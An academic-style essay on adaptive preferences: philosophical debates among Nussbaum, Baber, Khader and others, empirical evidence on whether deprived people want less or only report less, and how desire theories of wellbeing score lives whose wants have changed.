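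If Baber is right, we should expect these women to take the better option when somebody offers it, as Vasanti did. She ranked a home without beatings above a home with beatings, and both above the street, which she thought was her only alternative to staying. She left when her family, against custom, took her back. Nussbaum has little to dispute here, since on her account too Vasanti had always wanted the violence to stop.

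The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh is harder to interpret. Baber doubts that, before the programme, they would have turned down clean water or said that they enjoyed being malnourished, and she is surely right. They had seen nothing improve, didn't expect that to change, and saw no point in getting upset. But the programme taught them about health as well as about what they could ask for, so their later demands don't show which of these made the difference. A better test would have been to install a tap in the village first and see who used it. Some of the changes, such as keeping flies off their food, also required no new supplies, so a lack of options doesn't explain why the women hadn't made them earlier. Baber would attribute this to a lack of information.

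There is much less evidence about Jayamma. Baber calls it "highly speculative" of Nussbaum to say that Jayamma had no concept of herself as a person with rights, but the preference ranking Baber attributes to her is also conjecture. Jayamma would very likely accept better pay for the same work, but it is less obvious that she would choose to have her husband do half the housework if she had always thought of it as a woman's job.

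Baber accepts that some preferences change. In 1973 a robber held several bank employees hostage in a vault in Stockholm, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with her captors. She had a chance of rescue and didn't want it. Baber thinks such cases are rare among poor women, who generally accept better options eagerly once they believe those options are real.

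Microfinance may provide more ordinary exceptions. Some poor women still prefer a subordinate place at home after getting a loan meant to give them more power. The philosopher Serene Khader calls this the self-subordination social recognition paradox. A woman may win respect from the people around her by deferring to her husband, and a loan doesn't replace that respect.

Women's answers about wife-beating raise a similar difficulty. In Rwanda, 96% of women told the World Values Survey that wife-beating can be justified. Baber suspects that many women in such surveys were reporting the local rules, especially if they had never heard of any others. She points out that in Nigeria the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and that education and household wealth are the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. This fits her view that people need to know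 about other ways of living, but it fits equally well with the view that education changes people's values.

Baber's position is easier to defend because she defines a preference as what someone would choose after careful thought and with all the relevant information, which makes it an idealised preference. The women's actual preferences, before anyone told them anything, may have adapted while their idealised preferences stayed the same. Nussbaum and Baber could then both be right about Andhra Pradesh, and the measure of wellbeing Baber defends doesn't take actual wants at face value either.

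An official using such a measure could not just ask the villagers what they want. She would have to inform them first, or make them a real offer. Even then, she would get only a ranking, as with Anna's choices. Baber accepts this limit because, on her account, an outcome is good or bad only in comparison with others. But Sen wants to be able to say that somebody is badly off in absolute terms.

### Khader's definition and method

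Khader agrees with Nussbaum that we need some idea of a good life to pick out the troubling cases. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), Khader argues that asking whether people formed their preferences autonomously picks out the wrong cases and gives public institutions poor guidance. In her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she also rejects theories that build good values into autonomy itself. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks these theories would recommend morally objectionable ways of changing people's preferences.

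The book's definition has three parts. A preference is adaptive if

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
- she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing;
- we don't think she would have formed it in conditions that were good for it.

The restriction to *basic* flourishing is deliberate, because people from different cultures agree more about nourishment and health than about the best sort of life. Each part also rules something out. A rich man who smokes forty cigarettes a day has a preference that is bad for him, but he didn't form it in deprivation. Anna's preference for farming came from a lack of options, but a farmer can flourish perfectly well at a basic level, so on this definition her preference isn't adaptive. The Andhra Pradesh women's lack of interest in sanitation probably meets all three conditions. (Dorsey objects to both Khader and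 Nussbaum that whatever is wrong with such preferences, it isn't that they are adaptive.)

Khader wrote the definition for development workers. She wants a worker who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences to talk with its members first, to find out how the preferences affect their basic flourishing. If good reasons for suspicion remain, the worker and the group should look together for a way to change things. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns compares this approach with a project in which Ina Conradie worked with women in a South African township.

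Suppose a worker notices that the mothers in a village eat last and least, and concludes that they have learned to think little of themselves. Khader warns of three mistakes the worker might be making. The mothers' husbands may control the food, in which case she has mistaken an outside constraint for a state of mind. The mothers may be eating less to pay a daughter's school fees, in which case she has mistaken a trade-off between two things they value for a sign that they care little about food. Or she may fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike her own, as when she pities women who share a crowded house with relatives whose company they enjoy.

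Much of Baber's case against Nussbaum is that she makes such mistakes. Jayamma faced a constraint and Vasanti accepted a trade-off, but Baber thinks Nussbaum attributed both to the women's psychology. Khader's method could therefore accommodate much of the criticism without abandoning the claim that some preferences really have adapted.

The method depends on honest conversation, which may be hard to get. Villagers who hope the worker will pay for a well have a reason to tell her what she wants to hear. She also decides when the reasons for suspicion are good enough. Talking first makes an error less likely, but the worker could still persuade a woman to give up a preference that suited her.

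### Adaptation within the capability approach

Sen and Nussbaum turned to capabilities because adaptation distorts wants. LibreTexts describes two ways the problem remains: people with adapted wants may help decide which capabilities count, and they decide which of their own capabilities to use.

If a community chooses its list of capabilities democratically, members who have learned to expect little may leave off things they think they can never have. The women in Andhra Pradesh might have left out clean water. Nussbaum's list is less vulnerable to this problem, because she won't remove an item on account of a habitual preference against it. Still, she wants people from many cultures to endorse the list, and she trusts their judgement most when they are educated, secure, free from intimidation and respected as equals. Those conditions closely resemble items on the list. So, by her own standards,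 the people best able to judge what the deprived are missing are no longer so deprived themselves.

The difficulty with using capabilities comes from Nussbaum's respect for choice. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) says that she avoids paternalism partly by making capability the political goal and leaving actual functioning to each person. Suppose a nursing college opens in Anna's village and her daughter doesn't apply. The daughter may have considered nursing and preferred something else, or she may have grown up hearing that it isn't for people like them. She has the opportunity in both cases, so an official who counts opportunities will record no problem.

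Tania Burchardt found signs of this in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Burchardt concludes that such a systematic link is an injustice, even though the teenagers made the choice themselves. One of Khader's warnings also applies here, because a poor family may need a teenager's wages, in which case staying at school was never a real opportunity.

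Officials could check functionings, such as whether people are educated or well fed. They would then correctly count the daughter who never applied as deprived, but they would also count the fasting monk. Researchers with large surveys can compare the choices of different classes, castes or sexes, and a steady gap suggests that some people have adapted their preferences. The researchers still can't tell from the gap which individuals have adapted, or what those people would otherwise have chosen.

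Adaptation can also distort measures of how much freedom a set of options gives. Sen argued that this freedom depends on the value of the options as well as their number, and economists have often used the person's own preferences to measure that value. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, proposes a solution and illustrates the problem with Bob, who can be a doctor or a farmer and prefers medicine. A new government then bans medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

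Costella uses a ranking by Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu. To compare two option sets A and B, put all the options together, pick out the "essential" ones, E(A ∪ B), and count how many of them each set contains. A offers at least as much freedom as B if

#[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B]

Suppose only Bob's favourite option is essential. While he prefers medicine, the ban has made him less free, because the old set contains one essential option and the new set contains none. Once he prefers farming, each set contains one, and the ban seems to have left him as free as before.

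Some economists respond by counting only the preferences that it would be reasonable for Bob to have, but they disagree about which those are. Costella keeps his actual preferences and changes what makes an option essential. Choosing a career lets Bob express what he cares about, and it does so partly because he could have chosen differently. On her account, a rejected option adds to this if he can compare it with his favourite, isn't indifferent between the two, and doesn't think it worse in every respect he cares about. Even after he adapts, Bob presumably still thinks medicine better in some way, perhaps because doctors save lives. It therefore goes on counting:

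| What counts as essential | Old set v. new set, before Bob adapts | Old set v. new set, after he adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Only his favourite | 1 v. 0 | 1 v. 1 |
| Every option that helps him express himself | 2 v. 1 | 2 v. 1 |

The repair works as long as adaptation changes only how much weight people give to the things they care about. It would work for Anna if she still cares about looking after the sick. Costella acknowledges that it fails when a society shapes what people care about, which she calls *higher-order adaptation*. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt is worse than a long dress in every respect. Costella treats this as a separate problem and leaves it unsolved, though it is the one that has most concerned feminist writers such as Khader. If a woman's upbringing has taught her that paid work is improper, exhausting and bad for her children,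 and has no benefits, then a government could ban her from working and Costella's ranking would show no loss.

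## Whether deprived people want less or only report less

Suppose an interviewer visits the villages around Anna's farm to ask people about their health. Marta, who is sixty, has had lung disease for years. She no longer goes to church because the hill up to it leaves her too breathless. She tells the interviewer that her health is good.

Her answer could have at least four explanations:

- **Changed wants.** She no longer wants to go to church or to walk anywhere steep, so her lungs don't keep her from anything she cares about.
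- **Hedonic adaptation.** She still wants to go, but missing church has stopped making her unhappy. Her feelings have drifted back towards where they were before she fell ill.
- **Scale recalibration.** She feels as bad about it as ever, but by "good" she now means something like "good for a woman of my age round here".
- **Ignorance of her condition.** She thinks everyone gets breathless at sixty, and no doctor has told her otherwise.

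Only the first case could be an adaptive preference. In the other three, Marta still wants things she doesn't have, so a desire theorist can say that she is badly off even if her answers are cheerful. Sen's argument against judging people by their wants therefore needs evidence that their wants have changed. Evidence of the other three cases would count against surveys of happiness or self-rated health instead.

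The four can also occur together, and there are others. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for modelling hedonic adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to unemployment the way their eyes get used to the dark. They point out that someone can have a feeling without noticing it, notice it without forming a judgement about it, and form a judgement without telling anyone. The explanations they collect from earlier work include norms of modesty and gratitude, so Marta may say "good" because she was brought up not to complain.

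### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to find out whether Marta's wants have changed is to offer her a lift to church. If she trusts the offer and still turns it down, she has probably stopped wanting to go, or at least come to prefer staying at home. If she accepts, she still wanted to go, but that doesn't show how much. Churchgoing may once have been the most important part of her week and now be only slightly better than an empty morning. To find out, the interviewer would have to ask what she would give up to go.

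Economists make a related point about satisfaction scores, which can recover while a person's ranking of the options stays the same. Say a man's wages fall from 2,000 to 1,200 a month. His life satisfaction drops from 7 out of 10 to 5, and three years later it is back at 7. He would still prefer the old wage, and he would work ten extra hours a week to get it back. His score suggests a full recovery, but he wants the lost money as much as he did on the day of the cut. (The high wellbeing that many disabled people report raises the same question.)

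Hedonic adaptation and scale recalibration are harder to separate, because either can bring a lowered rating back up. One method is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Marta rates her own health 4 out of 5, and a woman in the city rates hers 3. The interviewer then describes someone who has to stop for breath after a hundred metres on flat ground. Marta gives this person a 4 and the city woman gives them a 2. Marta rated her own health the same as the invented person's, while the city woman rated her own higher, so Marta's higher score probably doesn't mean she is the healthier of the two women.

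Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, note that vignettes work only if people judge the invented person and themselves by the same standard. That assumption is worrying here because a woman who has learned to make light of her own troubles might call the invented person's health terrible and her own fine, and the vignette would then miss her underreporting. A vignette also can't reveal a disease that the respondent doesn't know she has, which would take an examination to find.

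### Self-reported illness in India

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen thought the widows had come to accept their deprivation and stopped seeing it as something to complain about, not that they were so much healthier.

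Health alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap between the widows' and widowers' answers. The two groups may also have differed in age, and some widows may have thought it improper to complain to a stranger. What counts as "indifferent" health also depends heavily on the respondent's own standards, so recalibration would explain the answers quite well. The answers don't show that the widows had stopped wanting to be healthy.

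Sen also pointed out that people in Kerala, in southern India, reported worse health than people in Bihar, the country's poorest region, although they lived much longer. Kerala's high rate of reported illness has persisted. Bramhankar, Dhar and Sharma (2024), in *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, used four national surveys that recorded who had been ill in the previous fifteen days. In 1995 the rate was 112 per thousand people in Kerala and 56 in India as a whole. The rates were 370 and 106 in 2014, and 294 and 79 in 2018.

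People in Kerala may report more illness than other Indians because they have more schooling and better access to clinics, and so expect more of their bodies and notice when something is wrong. They may also report more because more of them are old. In 2018, Indians aged sixty and over reported illness at a rate of 304 per thousand, compared with 43 for those aged 15 to 44. Age must account for part of the gap, but not all of it, because in 2014 Kerala's rate for its entire population, children included, was higher than the national rate of 337 for people over sixty.

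Better diagnosis is a more promising alternative explanation. In 2018, the reported rate of non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, was 177 per thousand in Kerala and 30 per thousand in India, a difference that accounts for about two-thirds of the total gap in reported illness. People often learn that they have such a disease only when a doctor tells them. Richer Indians also reported more illness than poorer ones, with 126 per thousand in the top spending group and 52 in the bottom one. They can see doctors more easily, but they may also have higher expectations, so the difference is consistent with both explanations. Illiterate people reported more illness than graduates, which fits neither explanation very well, though that could be because they are older.

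Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, checked people's answers against tests, using a 2010 survey of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Interviewers asked respondents whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, and then took three readings.

| State | Reported a diagnosis | High reading on the test | Share of those with a high reading who reported no diagnosis |
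|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |
| All four | 17% | 43% | 77% |

Anyone who relied on the first column would think that high blood pressure was eleven times as common in Kerala as in Rajasthan. According to the readings, it was more common in Rajasthan. This looks very much like Sen's paradox, and it needs no lowered expectations to produce it. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and someone who has never seen a doctor can truthfully answer that no doctor has told her she has it. (In Kerala, 28% of those with normal readings reported a diagnosis. Some of them may have been taking medicine that worked.)

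The overall gap between tests and reports was 26 percentage points, and Onur and Velamuri say that an earlier study found a similar gap in England. So people don't have to be especially deprived to be unaware of their blood pressure. Deprivation probably widened the gap, since literate respondents and those with indoor plumbing were somewhat less likely to have missed the disease, but household spending made no clear difference.

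Lung disease is closer to Marta's case, because it tends to cause coughing and breathlessness that people can notice and then dismiss. Only 4% of respondents reported a diagnosis, while 43% of those with usable tests had obstructed airways. Of those with obstructed airways, 96% reported no diagnosis. Perhaps some had got used to breathlessness. But the interviewers had again asked about diagnoses, and only 577 people had usable tests. Onur and Velamuri also applied the same cut-off at every age, although lung function normally declines with age.

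These errors are a serious problem for studies that use self-reports to measure the effects of illness. Onur and Velamuri calculate that an analysis based on reported high blood pressure would understate its effect by 83%. If the disease cut people's earnings by 10%, the estimated loss would be less than 2%. The errors are much more limited as evidence about adaptation, because people can want good health very much and wrongly believe they have it.

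Chen and Mahal looked more directly at people's standards. Using data on about 34,000 Indians aged sixty and over, they tested whether people in different groups rated their general health the same way when they had the same record of hospital stays, chronic illnesses and disabilities. Women with the same recorded problems rated their health differently in different regions. Within regions, Chen and Mahal found little sign that standards differed between men and women, or between people with and without primary schooling.

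If deprivation generally led people to call poor health good, we would expect women and the unschooled to rate their health more generously. But the method cannot distinguish a group whose members have all lowered all their standards by the same amount from a group that is healthier. The records of chronic illness also depend partly on diagnosis, so an unschooled woman with undetected heart disease would be counted as healthy. The lack of a difference is therefore only modest evidence against adaptation.

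### Long spells of poverty in Germany

A survey that returns to the same people every year can show whether their satisfaction recovers. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) uses such a survey of almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They counted as poor in any year when their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median.

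They compared each person's answers with the same person's answers in other years, so it didn't matter if some people were naturally cheerful or generous with their scores. Someone just below the poverty line was 0.138 points less satisfied than when not poor. The loss grew with the depth of poverty, and for someone on half the poverty-line income it was

0.138 + (0.5 × 0.429) ≈ 0.35

which is about as large as the drop when a couple separates.

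The researchers then divided poor people by how long they had been poor. If people adapt, the loss should shrink over time. The researchers wrote instead that poverty "starts off bad and pretty much stays bad". The loss was 0.23 points in the first year, 0.22 in the third, 0.27 in the fifth and 0.21 after more than five years.

Women who had been poor for more than five years did recover somewhat, with their loss shrinking from 0.29 points to 0.13. Men's loss grew from 0.14 to 0.31. The women's recovery came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been getting over the death of a husband. Fewer than 300 of the women's spells of poverty lasted more than five years, so neither figure deserves much weight on its own.

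The pattern stayed flat when the researchers controlled for the depth of poverty, in case people were adapting while getting poorer and the two effects cancelled out. They also found no recovery when they analysed only the longer spells, in case the people who escape early are the ones who would have adapted. Unemployment, which people are known not to get used to, doesn't explain the result either. Fewer than a tenth of the spells began with a lost job, and satisfaction recovered more in those spells than in the others, probably because many of these people found work again while they were still poor. Adaptation could still have been hidden if people used up their savings as the years passed, so that life got harder even on the same income.

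Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, in an earlier study using the same survey, found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Clark and colleagues reply that few of those changes took anyone into poverty. The two findings are compatible if people get used to earning somewhat more or less, but not to being unable to pay for things they need.

*Poverty and Well-Being* (2013), a working paper that also uses German panel data, finds that people who were once poor have lower life satisfaction even after they escape poverty. If poverty had taught them to be content with little, they should have been unusually easy to satisfy afterwards.

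These results are strong evidence against hedonic adaptation among Germans who become poor. They also count against scale recalibration, unless people felt steadily worse and softened their scores by just enough to hide it. But they apply less well to the people Sen had in mind. The researchers had to see a spell of poverty begin to know how long it had lasted, so they left out the spells of everyone who was already poor when first interviewed. Those who remained had seen their real income fall by over 40% on average, so they could typically remember something better, while a labourer born into poverty may have nothing to compare it with.

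The German respondents were also rating their satisfaction, which can stay low even when wants shrink.

### What poor people think is enough

Researchers in poorer countries have asked people how much they think a person needs, which is closer to asking what they want. Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?*, asked how much a person needs to get by and to live well. People who earned more, or whose neighbours earned more, said a higher income was needed. People with more education also thought more education was necessary.

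We would expect this if people with little learn to ask for little. But it compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's standards fell. People who thought education essential may have stayed at school longer for that reason. And a woman who has raised four children on a small income may name a low figure because she knows how to manage on little, while still wanting much more.

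Health followed a different pattern. Where more of their neighbours were ill, people thought that more health was necessary to get by, rather than coming to see it as a luxury. Perhaps they had seen what happens to a family when someone can no longer work.

Other evidence also hints at low standards. In a survey in three South African locations, Clark and Qizilbash found that some people would call someone poor only if they were extremely badly off. Yet many households were poor even by those standards, including some without education or health care. Carol Graham, who has studied happiness in very rich and very poor countries, suggests that adaptation may help explain why most citizens of some poor and corrupt societies report being fairly happy. But on average, according to Clark and colleagues' summary of earlier research, richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same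 country, and people in richer countries are more satisfied than people in poorer ones. Complete adaptation would have erased both differences.

### Aspirations at sixteen

The best evidence about wants themselves concerns what young people hope to become. The 1970 British Cohort Study asked its members about this in 1986, when they were sixteen. Burchardt's *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (2009) examines disadvantages including having a health problem, growing up in a family short of money and living in poor housing. Burchardt ranked the jobs the teenagers hoped for by social class and compared them with the jobs they held at twenty-six.

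Burchardt's criticism was aimed partly at Sen, who thinks that people have "agency goals", aims beyond their own immediate wellbeing, and that it matters whether they can achieve them. She argues that goals are as open to adaptation as happiness is. Two girls might leave the same school with the same exam results. One wants to be a doctor but doesn't get into medical school, while the other, from a poorer home, wants to work in a shop and does. If we count achieved goals, the second girl is doing better. Burchardt proposes looking at both the opportunities a person had while forming her goals and those she has while pursuing them.

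The link Burchardt found between past deprivation and leaving education is some of the clearest evidence that a lack of options can shape what people aim for. But Burchardt acknowledges that young people, particularly those from lower social classes, may have good reasons of their own for not going on to higher education. The teenagers may also have been describing what they expected rather than what they wanted.

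Later British studies have reached different conclusions about this. What Works Wellbeing's *All I have to do is dream* describes children from lower-status families limiting even the occupations they aspire to. But several small qualitative studies cited in *Children's aspirations and emotional and behavioural problems* found high aspirations in all social groups, with poorer children and parents less confident of achieving them. If the second account is right, many of these children are resigned, in Breakey's sense, but still want to be doctors. A teacher would then help them more by assisting with their applications than by trying to raise ambitions that are already high.

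A questionnaire can partly separate people who want less from those who only report wanting less by asking both "What would you like to be?" and "What do you think you will be?" Experiments can do this better by showing poor people new possibilities and then measuring what they aim for.

### How common adapted wants are

There is no good estimate of the share of deprived people whose wants have adapted. The development researcher David Clark, who co-wrote the African and South African studies, reviewed the evidence in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2007). He concluded that adaptation is "not ubiquitous", and that where it does happen it often seems to take a much less damaging form than philosophers have supposed. The later German results seem to further weaken the idea that poor people become content, at least for people who were once better off.

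Adapted wants are probably common in some parts of life and fairly rare in others. The evidence is strongest for education and careers, where deprivation is linked both to what people think is necessary and to what they try for. It is weaker for income. Poor people may name a smaller sum as enough, but they remain dissatisfied, and few would turn down more money. For health, missed diagnoses explain much of the large gaps in the Indian data, and there is little evidence that sick people stop wanting to be well.

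One possible reason for the difference is that people are reminded of some things they lack more often than others. Rent is due every month and a bad chest hurts on every hill, so it is hard to stop wanting money or health, but little in Anna's life reminds her that she isn't a nurse. If this is right, a measure of satisfied wants will be most misleading about opportunities that people lost early and have had little reason to think about since.

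## How desire theories score a life whose wants have changed

Suppose we could be sure that Anna no longer wants to be a nurse and isn't just keeping quiet about it. Desire theorists could still disagree about how well her life is going, because there is more than one way to add up a person's wants.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest rule. Getting something you want is good for you in proportion to how strongly you want it, and failing to get it is bad for you in the same proportion. So we add up the strengths of a person's satisfied desires and subtract the strengths of her frustrated ones:

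score = (strength of satisfied desires) − (strength of frustrated desires)

The rule uses people's actual preferences without correcting them for ignorance or a bad upbringing. It counts only things that people want for their own sake, so someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band gains from hearing the band, not from the player coming on. A person must also still want the thing while she has it. Someone who longs for fame today but loses interest overnight gets no benefit from becoming famous tomorrow.

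### Totals and shares

Anna's life could have gone two ways. In Life A she stays on the farm and wants only to have her children close by (strength 4) and to get a fair price for her milk (strength 3), and she has both. In Life B the college was within reach. She still wants those two things and has them, since her husband looks after the cows. She also wants to be a nurse (strength 8), and she is one. But working in a hospital has made her want to run her own ward (strength 6), which she will never do.

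| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Total | Satisfied share, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 4 + 3 | none | 7 | 7 out of 7, or 100% |
| Life B | 4 + 3 + 8 | 6 | 9 | 15 out of 21, or about 71% |

Life B has the higher total, but Life A has the higher share. (If we ignore strength and just count wants, Anna gets three out of four in Life B, so Life A still has the higher share.)

The share of a person's desires that are satisfied is a strange measure of how well their life goes. A woman who wants only a cup of tea, and has one, would score 100%, so she would be doing as well as anyone could. But if getting what you want is good for you, getting a second thing you want should make you better off.

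A desire theorist who uses totals can therefore say that Anna is worse off in Life A without calling any of her wants mistaken. On this view, a fair price for her milk is as good for her as she thinks, but Life A contains less that she both wants and can get.

Heathwood uses this idea to explain what could be wrong with poor taste. He imagines that he likes Muzak (bland background music) and mashed potatoes, while his twin likes Mozart and fine cooking, and that both usually get what they like. The twin may still be better off, because the Muzak lover will probably get bored and then have nothing he wants to hear. People who have learned to love Mozart also tend to want it more intensely, so they gain more from hearing it. But if the twins spend an hour in a dentist's waiting room, each listening to his preferred music and wanting it equally, Heathwood thinks they are equally well off, even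 though Mozart is better music.

In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) applies this kind of theory to people who have adapted to oppression. Philosophers often cite such cases as a reason to count only the wants that people would have under better conditions. Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace these people's actual attitudes. He argues that a theory based on actual attitudes can already explain why their wellbeing shouldn't be restricted to getting what they have adapted to want.

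### When losing a want does harm

Totals do not make adaptation bad in every case. Whether it was bad for Anna to lose her wish to be a nurse depends on whether she could have become one:

| | No college within reach | College within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anna still wants to be a nurse | 4 + 3 − 8 = −1 | 4 + 3 + 8 − 6 = 9 |
| Anna has stopped wanting it | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

If she doesn't go to college, losing the wish to go raises her score from −1 to 7. This is a numerical version of Breakey's argument for giving up hopeless desires. Heathwood accepts a similar point in a footnote, that a person who will never be able to afford fancy dinners or concert tickets is probably better off keeping simple tastes.

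Losing the wish harms Anna only if a college place is available to her or later becomes available. If a college opens when she is forty, giving her a place will add nothing to her score unless she starts wanting it again. So on this view, the lack of a college caused the original harm, and Anna's adaptation reduced that harm at the time but made it harder to repair.

Totals also count past frustration, which a survey of Anna at forty would leave out. Suppose her wish to be a nurse lasted ten years before it faded. If we score each year separately, that frustration lowers her total by 8 × 10 = 80 points, however content she is now. If she had kept the wish until she was forty, it would have lowered her total by 8 × 24 = 192 points.

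The result for Lives A and B depends heavily on the numbers. Bigger wants make a life better only if they are mostly satisfied. Life B scores higher than Life A because becoming a nurse adds 8 points and failing to get the ward subtracts only 6. If Anna had wanted the ward with a strength of 9, Life B would have scored 6, which is less than Life A.

Some philosophers, such as Christoph Fehige, count only frustrated wants, so wanting something and getting it is no better than never having wanted it. Life A then scores 0 and Life B scores −6, and shrunken wants could never make anyone worse off. But this view also implies that a happy life with one small disappointment is worse than never having lived, which few people will believe.

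There is a practical problem too. Anna's choices reveal only how she ranks her options, so nobody could work out either total from them.

### Wants that are too easy to satisfy

If gaining and satisfying new wants can make a life better, we could improve people's lives by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit thought this was a serious objection to scoring a life by its total desire satisfaction. In a case that Heathwood quotes, Parfit offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you as much of the drug as you need.

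Suppose your morning desire for the drug has a strength of 9, and your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 5. If satisfied desires add to your score and frustrated ones subtract from it, you gain 9 − 5 = 4 points a day. Yet Parfit expected few people to accept his offer to addict them and supply the drug.

A desire theorist could count only the desires that people want to have, which would probably rule out the addict's. But then nothing would be good for people who live in the moment and never think about which desires they want to have, or for animals, which can't think about it at all.

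Parfit preferred to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. For example, you would probably rather not live as an addict. If you became one, that preference would count, but your desire for each morning's injection wouldn't. Some people have no global desires, though, and it isn't obvious that global desires should always override more particular ones.

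Heathwood also suggests that a desire theorist could count only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person. We sometimes say that people want something when they are disposed to try to get it, even if it holds no real appeal for them. The addict seems to want the drug only in this sense.

These replies may work for the addict's case, but they work much less well for Anna's. She doesn't want to lose her desire for a fair milk price, and the prospect of one appeals to her. If we ask about her life as a whole, we will get one answer at sixteen and another at forty.

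### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of the problem, in which an imaginary device performs minor brain surgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates you any more, but you have no motive to change anything and sink into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, which creates a fake world to match people's desires, the desire machine changes their desires to match the real world.

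Desire theorists can't object, as they do to the experience machine, that the users don't really get what they want. The users satisfy 100% of their desires. Their total desire satisfaction could be enormous too, although people that lethargic might not want anything very strongly.

Some desire theorists will accept that the users are very well off. Heathwood says this about a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. He thinks we find such a life pathetic because it ranks low in achievement, excellence and dignity, which we care about in addition to wellbeing.

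He could say the same about Anna, and about someone who has adapted to much worse conditions. Their wellbeing might be high even though their lives lack other things that matter. This position is consistent, but it implies that a measure of wellbeing can't capture much of what troubles critics about adaptation. It may also seem to give governments a reason to build the machine. Heathwood can resist this, because he doubts that everyone else has a reason to bring something about just because it is good for one person.

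*The Desire Machine* proposes a different scoring rule. It starts from the idea that attitudes can fit their objects or fail to fit them. Fear is fitting when the thing you fear could harm you, and admiration is fitting when its object is admirable. In the same way, a desire is fitting when its object is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to wellbeing. If we keep Heathwood's strengths as well, the contribution of a satisfied desire is

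strength × fittingness

Suppose that before you enter the machine, your satisfied desires have a total strength of 14 and each has a fittingness of 0.9. They contribute 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 to your wellbeing. Afterwards, their total strength is 50, but you now want all the world's injustices to happen and want nothing ever to improve. If their average fittingness falls to 0.2, they contribute 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the machine has made you worse off.

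The drawback of this proposal is that a person's good no longer depends only on what she wants. What is desirable can still vary between individuals. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, for instance, but not for its owner. But people can't make something desirable just by desiring it, and many desire theorists adopted their theory precisely to avoid a standard that is independent of people's desires.

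The weights also don't help much with Anna, since it is fitting to want your children close by. They would help with a woman who wants to eat last because she thinks her hunger matters less than her husband's. If Anna is badly off, it is because she lacks a want, and reweighting the wants she has can't make up for that.

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, looks for objective guidance within a theory that still grounds wellbeing in a person's own attitudes, such as what she desires, enjoys or believes to be good. If this works, we could advise people to change their values without appealing to a list of goods. The desire machine is a good test for any theory with this aim. If the best values to have are simply those the world will satisfy, we should advise everyone to enter the machine.

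### Which wants should judge the change

So far we have scored each life by the wants that someone has while living it. We could instead judge both lives by the same set of wants, but then we have to decide which set to use. Here are some invented scores for Anna:

| Whose wants we use | Life on the farm | Life as a nurse | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's at sixteen | 2 | 8 | Nurse |
| Anna's at forty, on the farm | 7 | 1 | Farm |
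| Those she would have in each life | 7 | 9 | Nurse |

The last row uses the farmer's wants to score the farm and the nurse's wants to score the hospital, so it repeats the totals for Lives A and B.

If we judge by earlier wants, we will reject almost every change in what a person wants. As *The Desire Machine* points out, once you stop wanting something you stop trying to get it, so losing a desire is nearly always bad from the point of view of someone who still has it. We would have to conclude that children who gave up on becoming astronauts made a huge mistake.

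Heathwood gives an example in which earlier wants seem to count for nothing. Someone plans for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but on the day he strongly doesn't want to. It is probably better for him not to jump. Putting Anna through nursing college at forty because she wanted it as a girl would be a bit like making him jump. But Heathwood adds that if the man would regret not jumping for years afterward, perhaps he should have forced himself. So wants about the past may matter, even if earlier wants about the future don't.

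Judging a life by the person's later wants tends to favor whichever life they actually lived. Anna prefers the farm after becoming a farmer, but she would have preferred the hospital if she had become a nurse. A government that judged its policies this way could close a college and eventually find that people were glad it had.

The comparison in the last row is fairer, because each life is judged by the person who would live it. *The Desire Machine* reports that the philosopher Krister Bykvist has defended a principle of this sort. If one of your possible future selves would want her life more than another would want hers, the first life is better for you. Anna the nurse wants her life with a strength of 9 and Anna the farmer wants hers with a strength of 7, so on this principle nursing is better for Anna.

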